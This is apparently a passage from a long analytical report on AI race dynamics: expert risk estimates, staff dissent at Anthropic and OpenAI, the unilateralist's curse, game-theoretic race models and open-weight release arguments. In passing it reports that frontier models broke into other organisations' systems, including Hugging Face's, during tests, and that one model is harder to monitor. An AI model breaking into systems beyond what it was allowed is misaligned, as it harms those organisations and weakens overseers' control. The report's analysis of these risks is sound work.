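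The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then founded AMI Labs. He considers any probability of doom a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' list of estimates includes nobody from a Chinese developer. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a plan to build superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but this doesn't show how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is.

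### What the surveys measured

Surveys cover far more people, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question named loss of control over advanced AI as the cause (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The questions also set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than the numbers alone suggest.

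Answers to the 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers also varied with the question, and the survey predates most of the advances that now worry people at the companies.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a method designed to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, assuming that companies and governments would take no further measures against them. For 18 of the 24, the average probability they gave for a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent. The average was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. For competition between developers,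 it was 16.6 per cent.

The experts' 21.5 per cent is for a much milder event than Amodei's 25. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. A severe cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line.

They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants saw roughly a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. If that risk were the same every year, it would come to about 0.4 per cent per decade. Hubinger's estimate is at least 25 times as high. Part of the gap may reflect evidence that appeared after the tournament, but informed people clearly disagree about extinction far more than the usual range of 10 to 25 per cent suggests.

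None of these probabilities comes from a record of past cases. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, but he calls such numbers a gut feeling. If developers' estimates are gut feelings, their errors are probably large, and in the basic model, larger errors make the curse worse.

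### Disagreement inside the companies

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to get there first.

Several current employees agreed with him in public. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that his concern was common among her peers and that no viable scientific plan yet existed for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Zeteo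 chose these posts because they were alarming, so they show that such fears exist at three companies but not how common they are. The best evidence of how many employees are worried is a letter from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

Sceptics have reasons to discount these warnings. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, lists marketing, blame-shifting and the hope of shaping regulation to suit the companies. However, Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving them up suggests that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

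By November the argument extended to specific models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Her sources may not be typical of the companies' thousands of employees, and "many" could mean a vocal minority or a majority.

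OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. So a company can agree to withhold a model from the public while its staff still disagree about whether to use it themselves, or whether they should have trained it.

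It is unclear whether the people in charge are more or less worried than their staff. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Employees at several companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and might put profit first. Both accounts could be right if senior researchers worry more than junior ones but executives worry less. Coxon suggested another explanation, that executives speak more calmly to the press than in private.

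A company's tone also varies with its audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only a brief mention of existential risk in the prospectus that Anthropic prepared for investors in October, a month after its staff had discussed human extinction in public. Outsiders who study a company's statements may therefore learn more about its intended audience than about its beliefs.

Resignations can make a company's staff more optimistic on average. If three of the ten people who advise on a release oppose it and one of them leaves, the share of opponents falls from 30 to 22 per cent. Before Coxon resigned, Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril (Fortune (2026)). But Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within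 days, and a researcher who leaves that publicly may put more pressure on a company than one who stays and loses the argument.

### Does the least worried developer set the pace?

In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave described Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all have closed models, as repeatedly overtaking one another at the end of 2025. Musk's Grok models were not far behind. The strongest open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, were less capable than the best closed ones. The table compares these positions with what people at each developer have said.

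| Developer | Stated view of the risk | Capability in late 2025 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High: 25% for a very bad outcome (Amodei), above 10% for extinction within a decade (Hubinger) | At the front | Closed |
| OpenAI | Mixed: its chief executive thinks extinction unlikely, but a board member and many staff are alarmed | At the front | Its best models are closed |
| Google | Risk "actually pretty high", but optimistic (Pichai) | At the front | Its best models are closed |
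| xAI | Up to 20% for "doom" (Musk) | Close behind | Its best models are closed |
| Meta | Very low (LeCun, then its chief AI scientist) | Further behind | Open |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No comparable public estimate | Further behind | Open |

Anthropic was ahead of Meta, the reverse of what we would expect if low worry put a company in the lead. However, LeCun spoke for himself and did not have the final say at Meta. The table rules out the claim that the least worried developer always leads, but it covers too few companies, with only one or two public remarks from each, to establish a general relationship between worry and pace.

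That claim is also stronger than anything the model of the curse implies. The model covers steps that every actor can take, such as publishing something they all possess. A developer that believes it is safe to reach the frontier still needs chips, skilled staff and a great deal of money to get there. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. The day before, critics had published a statement about the risks it was taking, which gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Investors' willingness to fund Anthropic may have increased its pace more than its own view of the danger did.

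A developer's estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe may also differ from its estimate of how its own next step would change that risk. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 25 per cent but believes that training the next model itself would lower it to 24, because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. Another puts the risk at 2 per cent and believes its own training run would raise it to 2.5. If both want only to avoid a catastrophe, the first goes ahead and the second holds back, even though the first is far more worried. The first may still be too optimistic about its own influence, which a survey of overall risk estimates would not detect.

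The record on open weights fits the prediction somewhat better. The developers whose people have voiced the most alarm keep their best models closed, while the main publishers of weights have said less about catastrophe or have played it down. But a company that trails the leaders can use openness to attract users, whatever it believes about the risk. Publishing a weaker model is also less dangerous, so it requires less optimism. And Z.AI, which publishes its weights, helped write the framework that stresses that publication is irreversible.

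Whose beliefs matter most also depends on the danger. People who want to misuse AI will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so for many risks, as Gleave puts it, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". For these risks the least careful developer matters most, even if it is months behind. If the danger is losing control of self-improving AI, the companies at the front matter most, and several of those have leaders or staff who are worried about catastrophe.

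Worry has slowed these companies a little. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated why their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But on 28 August OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. It released Astra to the public in early September. Within days, its chief scientist warned that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*), and the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

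### Whose belief decides within a company?

The model represents each developer as a single actor with a single estimate. In practice, a developer's decisions depend on the estimates of whoever can approve or stop a step, and at some companies very few people have that authority.

At Anthropic, Amodei and six other founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). The company has five classes of shares and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). But Mowshowitz says that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will take control only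 once enough founders have left.

The founders' extra votes are meant to protect them from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). Investors therefore have little formal power to demand a release. They still influence the company, because it needs their money and has to tell them how it will grow. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger fears, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

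Whether seven founders judge better than one chief executive depends on how independently they think. If a step has V* = −1 and their errors are independent, a majority of the seven would wrongly approve it 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for one person. But people who founded a company together probably share many of their assumptions. At a correlation of 0.8, a majority vote in a group of five wrongly approves the step 14 per cent of the time, so the group is only slightly more accurate than one person.

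Control is even more concentrated at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns 13 per cent of the company but controls 61 per cent of the votes, according to a Fortune headline shown beside Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (2026). OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation and a board with a safety committee. Christiano, a researcher worried about catastrophe, joined both the board and the committee. He can argue against a release, but he would need other members' support to stop it.

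Employees can object, sign letters or leave, but rarely have a vote on a release. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than earlier models, even though employees were "deeply concerned" about it.

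## How does the curse differ from a race?

A developer may release a model despite its own staff's worries because its leaders think the release will do good. The unilateralist's curse arises when those leaders are wrong. In a race, a developer releases a model early because it gains by being ahead of its rivals or loses by being behind, and it may do so even if it knows the release is harmful.

The curse arises from differing estimates and a race from rivalry, so either can occur without the other. Suppose that five developers pool all their profits and credit, so that none of them gains by being first. Their honest estimates still differ, and at least one of them takes a step with V* = −1 about 58 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the developers compete, but all know exactly how harmful the step is. Nobody takes it by mistake, but each may still take it to get ahead of the others.

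A useful test is whether a developer would accept a binding agreement under which everyone held back. A developer that sincerely thinks the step does good would refuse, while one that is moving only because of its rivals would accept. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two answers from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such answers are easy to give, but they suggest a race rather than the curse. The editors of *The Progressive*, by contrast, had no rival to beat and wanted to publish for its own sake.

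A developer's refusal to join an agreement is harder to interpret. Dasdan (2025) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that a developer expecting to win may prefer the race to any agreement that limits its gains.

When other developers hold back, a developer that cares only about the common good has evidence that the step is harmful, while a racer has a chance to take the lead.

### The prisoner's dilemma

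The AI company employees who called in July 2026 for tools to slow development also said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. A's payoff is listed first, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

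| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Neither has misjudged anything, so sharing information would not change what they do.

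Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and a rival could steal the model or sabotage the project. They conclude that, with these changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

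With the new numbers, however, A still does at least as well by racing. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore has a reason to race if it has any doubt that B will hold back. When B does hold back, A does better by holding back too only if racing alone would give it less than 3. If a mutual race were worse for A than domination by a rival, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention as a possibility, A should hold back even when B races.

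### Cutting safety to finish first

Bostrom also helped to develop the standard model of an AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, suppose that several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

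score = c − s

In a race, the team with the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero, whoever causes it.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the loser gets nothing. The leader's capability is 0.4 higher. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the other team can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. To be sure of winning, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where its rival would lose even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent, and both teams know it. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance would be 90 per cent.

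The chance of disaster falls if the loser gets a larger share of what the winner gets. If that share is half, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.8, because its rival would gain nothing by lowering its own safety level to overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams and greater enmity between them can both make an AI race more dangerous. Information about one another's capabilities can too, because closely matched teams learn how few precautions they can take without falling behind. Under the unilateralist's curse, sharing information usually helps, though much depends on what developers share. Test results that reveal a danger can correct an optimist's estimate, but news that a rival is only weeks behind may make the leader hurry.

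### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that even an enormous danger may fail to slow a race. He first circulated *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In his model, two rivals are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every kind of human mental work. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π, in which case the AGI is worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value and the leader gets the rest. If deployment goes wrong, each side loses D. The expected payoffs are

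leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer wants to move first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. What remains is (1 − S)πV − I > SπV, or

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A developer that considered only its own return would wait until the leader's payoff was above zero:

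V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

With I = 1, D = 5, S = 0 and π = 0.9, a developer moves first once AGI is worth 1.11, but expects a positive return only above 1.67. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At 1.4, for example, the leader expects to lose 0.24 and the follower 0.5, so each developer would rather lead. If D rises to 50, a developer expects a positive return only above 6.67, but still moves first at 1.11. Tan infers that even a serious AI accident would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

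This conclusion depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy anyway and leave it with the follower's payoff. Tan accepts that this assumption is built into his model. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than either loss.

Suppose instead that a developer is unsure what its rival will do. At a value of 1.4 and with D = 5, it should move first only if it thinks the rival is more than 48 per cent likely to deploy. With D = 50, that figure rises to about 95 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a developer that thinks its rival might wait, and has no effect only when the developer is certain that the rival will deploy.

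### The developer that trusts only itself

The cancellation also fails if a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. The catastrophe is then less likely if it leads than if it follows, and with S = 0 it moves first when

V > (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If a developer puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, the threshold falls from 1.11 to 0.56. With D = 10, the threshold falls to zero, so the developer would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying one. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes the developer act sooner. Tan thinks this reasoning appears in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all presented their companies as a safeguard against someone worse.

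This formula models preemption driven by distrust, although Tan says that it formalises the unilateralist's curse, in which the highest of many estimates determines whether anyone acts. If the developer knew that no rival would deploy, it would wait until AGI was worth 1.67, so it moves early only because of rivalry. The formula also leaves out the number of developers, which largely determines how often a mistake occurs in Bostrom and colleagues' model.

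Selection can still make such preemption more likely, because developers can only estimate how safe their rivals are. Suppose that AGI is worth 0.8, that D is 5, and that five developers would each deploy it safely 90 per cent of the time. Each knows its own chance of success, but its estimate of its rivals' chance is typically off by 5 percentage points. A developer then moves first if it puts its rivals' chance below 84.4 per cent, which any one of them would do about 13 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of the five would do so about half the time, and the most distrustful developer would start a race that none would have had reason to start if they had judged their rivals correctly.

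### Can enough danger stop a race?

When both sides can hold back together, a large enough danger can make restraint stable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that cooperation can last if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. One objection is that the paper models a choice made before the race has begun. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the competition between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same, instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

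In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be to deter two states from racing towards superintelligence. Each state chooses whether to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states when the loser gets nothing and small advantages matter a great deal. It shows the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

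| Cost of catastrophe | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

If the race is harder to predict, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, and the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Most people would probably consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But governments act on what they believe, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited. They also find that a state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch up, and they expect pausing to be harder with more states. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

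Companies that care only about profit might also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, which means the leader slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival catch up.

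Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on the risk. In one example, safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If racing carries a risk equivalent to fewer than 0.5 disasters per unit of time, firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, pacing is stable but unconditional racing is not. If safety research moved at 90 per cent of top speed, these limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would gain less by moving faster than safety research.

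Secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Distrust can also make pacing harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each suspect the other may never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even if each would have stopped had it trusted its rival.

Tan's model fits the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing can stop it. The other models fit the period before that, when one developer can still respond to another's restraint. But they all assume both sides know how great the danger is. If one side wrongly thinks racing is safe, its rival's fear will not be enough to sustain a pause, and the more optimistic side will determine how fast both move.

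### When both problems occur together

Like any other private gain, the advantage of being first lowers a developer's action threshold T. If being first is worth half a unit to each developer, T falls from 0 to −0.5. The chance that at least one of N developers takes a harmful step becomes

P = 1 − F(T − V*)^N

With V* = −1, each developer now holds back only if its error is below 0.5, which happens 69 per cent of the time. All five hold back 16 per cent of the time, so at least one takes the step 84 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. The table shows how this figure changes with the strength of the rivalry and the accuracy of the estimates.

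| Action threshold | Typical error of 1 | Typical error of 0.5 | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rivalry) | 58% | 11% | 0% |
| −0.5 (moderate rivalry) | 84% | 58% | 0% |
| −1.5 (intense rivalry) | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

Under moderate rivalry, developers would have to halve the errors in their estimates to bring the chance of the harmful step back down to 58 per cent. Under intense rivalry, better information makes the step more likely, because a developer with accurate estimates can see that it gains more by being first than it loses from the harm to the common good.

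Rivalry may also make the estimates less accurate by leaving less time for tests. If T is −0.5 and the typical error rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance that someone takes the step reaches 90 per cent.

Solving only one of the problems leaves much of the danger. Removing the rivalry alone lowers the risk from 84 per cent to 58 per cent. Leaving the decision to one developer that still wants to beat outside competitors lowers it from 84 per cent to 31 per cent. Doing both lowers it to 16 per cent.

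### Which remedies suit which problem?

A developer that has misjudged a step needs better evidence or a reason to give more weight to what others think, while one that knows the step is harmful needs different incentives or an assurance that its rivals will stop too.

| Remedy | Against the curse | Against a race |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling evidence about the danger | Helps, because individual errors partly cancel out | Helps little if everyone already knows the danger |
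| Pivotal-actor reasoning | Helps, because others' restraint is a warning | Does not help, because others' restraint is an opportunity |
| Sharing the winner's gains | Does not affect a developer that wants only the common good | Helps, because being first matters less |
| Liability for harm | Helps by raising the action threshold | Helps by making a reckless lead less profitable |
| Checking that rivals have stopped | Does not persuade an optimist to stop | Helps those who would stop if others did |
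| An outside safety standard | Helps if the tests detect what the optimist missed | Helps if it binds every competitor |

In Tan's example with equally safe developers, giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the threshold for moving first from 1.11 to 2.22. At that value, deployment no longer imposes an expected loss on the two developers taken together. A liability of 10 that fell only on the leader would have the same effect. This is twice D, the cost of a global catastrophe, and Tan admits that no company or state could put up that much as security. He argues that smaller sums would still discourage some reckless deployments.

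Delay can weaken the curse if developers learn more before they act, but *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) shows how a compulsory waiting period might make a race worse. In its model, two firms' AI systems become better and safer with time, but the first firm to release takes most of the market. If that share is 70 per cent, a firm in one version of the model is willing to release at 32 per cent of the highest possible quality, compared with 91 per cent for a firm without a rival.

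Suppose a regulator then makes each firm announce its model and wait before releasing it unchanged. The firms race to announce instead, and a fairly short wait can cut the quality to 17 per cent. Qi finds that a minimum standard works better, because a firm cannot meet it by announcing early. The result depends on the ban on changes during the wait, so a regulator could avoid the problem by letting firms keep improving their models.

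## What changes once one developer has acted?

When one developer releases a model, its rivals' decision about releasing their own changes. They have learned that someone with inside knowledge judged the release acceptable, which is some evidence that it is. Their own release may also add less harm than it would have earlier, because people can already get a similar model.

Other developers can learn a rival's judgment about a release without the model becoming available, and a model can become available without revealing anyone's judgment. If thieves steal a model's weights and publish them, a second release adds less harm, but nobody learns whether a careful developer would have approved the first. If a company announces a release for next month, its rivals learn its judgment at once, although no one can use the model yet. This difference matters because new test results can outweigh a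 rival's judgment, while stolen weights remain on the internet whatever the results show.

### Information cascades

Two 1992 papers explained how people who watch one another can all make the same mistake, even if each reasons correctly. One was Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. The other, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, called the pattern an "informational cascade".

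Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better, and each person also has a private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out what the first person's choice revealed, so the second falls back on the slight initial preference and also goes to A. Since the second person would have gone to A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and does the same. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together strongly favour B.

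The model of Bikhchandani and colleagues applies easily to AI developers. Suppose that developers decide one after another whether to release a new kind of model. The release is equally likely to be good or harmful, and the possible gain equals the possible loss. Each developer has a private test result that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see earlier developers' decisions but not their test results. The first developer follows its own result. The second developer makes the same decision as the first if its own result supports that decision. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.

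Suppose the first two developers both release. The third knows that the first had a favourable result and that the second probably did too. Even if its own result is unfavourable, the step is 57 per cent likely to be good, so it releases either way. Its decision therefore reveals nothing about its test, which leaves the fourth developer, and every later one, in the same position. If the first two both refuse, everyone else holds back. If they make different decisions, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

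| First two decisions | If the step is harmful | If the step is good |
|---|---|---|
| Both release, and all the others follow | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| Both hold back, and all the others follow | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| They differ, and the third starts afresh | 21% | 21% |

A wrong cascade can begin at every fresh start, so in a long line of developers, a harmful step ends in a cascade of releases 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25 per cent, of the time. A developer relying only on its own test would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so watching the others helps very little. If 15 developers instead pooled their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

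Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information. Even after a hundred releases, one unfavourable public test, no more accurate than any developer's own, would break the cascade, and the next developer with an unfavourable result would hold back. Developers that publish their test results therefore give their rivals much more information than those that publish only their models.

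### What restraint reveals

A refusal also gives evidence to the developers who can see it. If five developers with tests of this quality each decided without seeing the others' choices, at least one would release a harmful model 83 per cent of the time. With fifteen developers, that would rise to 99.5 per cent. If they decide in turn and can see every earlier choice, the chance of a harmful release is 40.5 per cent however many there are, because nobody releases once the first two have held back. But when a step is good, there is a 19.5 per cent chance that nobody ever takes it. Averaged over good and harmful steps, the group makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, the same as one developer alone.

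Pivotal-actor reasoning asks a developer to suppose that others have held back, whereas here it can see that they have. But companies seldom announce that they have shelved a model. OpenAI was a partial exception in August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence had suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and said that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. By explaining why, OpenAI gave rivals a reason to check their own models for the same problems, which a silent pause would not have done.

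If refusals stay hidden, a release is weak evidence that the step is good. Suppose a step is equally likely to have a true value of +1 or −1, and the developers are naive, with independent errors whose typical size is 1. The table shows what an outsider should conclude from one release.

| Developers able to release | Chance that the step is good if all we know is that at least one released | Chance that the step is good if one released and all the others declined |
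|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 77% | 50% |
| 3 | 71% | 16% |
| 5 | 63% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 51% | Practically 0% |

With twenty developers, someone would almost certainly have gone ahead whether the step was good or not, so a release is almost no evidence either way. If we know only that one company has released a model, that is some evidence that the release was a good idea. Learning that four others declined to do the same would shift the evidence against it, although the headline might look much the same.

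Suppose a developer put the step's value at −0.5 before a rival went ahead. If that rival was the only other company able to act, the developer should now think the step 66 per cent likely to be good, and it may reasonably follow. If the rival was one of five, and the developer does not know what the other four decided, the figure is only 39 per cent. The developer should then be less pessimistic than before, but not enough to change its decision.

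A model's record after release can be better evidence of whether it is harmful than the decision to release it. If a harmful model would cause visible damage within six months 90 per cent of the time, six months without visible damage raises the chance that the model is harmless from 50 to 91 per cent. If it would cause visible damage only 10 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 53 per cent. Developers can therefore learn a lot from a rival's release about common problems such as fraud, but much less about rare catastrophes.

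### "It is already out there"

A developer may also argue that its release can do little harm because a similar model is already available. Zhang calls the relevant quantity marginal risk, meaning the degree to which a new model adds to the risks already within reach. The calculation is

extra harm = harm with both models available − harm with only the earlier one

Releasing a second model adds no harm if the earlier one can do the same things, the same people can get it as easily and cheaply, and having a second model gives nobody a new opportunity.

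But if attackers gain nothing from the second model because they already have the first, hospitals and researchers who can use the first also gain little from the second. The second release then hardly matters to anyone except the developer, which may still want the customers. To show that the release does good, the developer has to name people who would benefit from its model but can't use the existing one, and explain why the same isn't true of attackers.

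Even models with similar test scores may not be interchangeable. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers found that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of biological knowledge. According to Zhang, the researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological risks. Zhang also warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

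A later model may be more capable than the earlier one, or easier to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows that models an economist would call substitutes can differ greatly in practice. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3 model, whose weights it published in July 2026. The smaller version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have. Anyone can download both models, but far fewer people can run Kimi K3 on their own machines.

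Price matters in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, running a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures do not measure how well each model performed. But if the two were equally capable, an attacker with a fixed budget could make almost 40 times as many attempts with V4-Pro, so the availability of GLM-5.2 would not make the release of V4-Pro harmless.

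Even when two models have the same abilities, the second release can also be worse than the first if its safeguards are weaker or if harm grows with each additional copy or group of users.

Repeated use of the argument raises the baseline. Suppose that every developer accepts a release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk. After ten releases that each add the full 10 per cent, the risk is about 2.6 times as high as at the start. A developer would miss this increase if it compared its model only with its rivals' latest releases, rather than with what was available several years earlier.

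Some developers may argue that a similar model will soon be available anyway. The British institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern holds, withholding a new model's weights delays public access to that level of ability by roughly half a year, which may be long enough to repair some software but not to replace it. The expectation that others will release can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, each can point to the other's release as proof that waiting would have been useless.

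### Whom does withholding delay?

In a model published in July 2026 and later revised, Daniel Commey considers which people a developer delays when it withholds the weights of an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, may steal the weights, train another system on its answers or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, cannot do any of these. Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few skills and would mostly do without the system if it were hard to get.

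Commey starts with a developer that already has the model and compares four policies from society's point of view: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Under controlled access, attackers and defenders wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Sophisticated attackers find one at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. In Commey's main example, the rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

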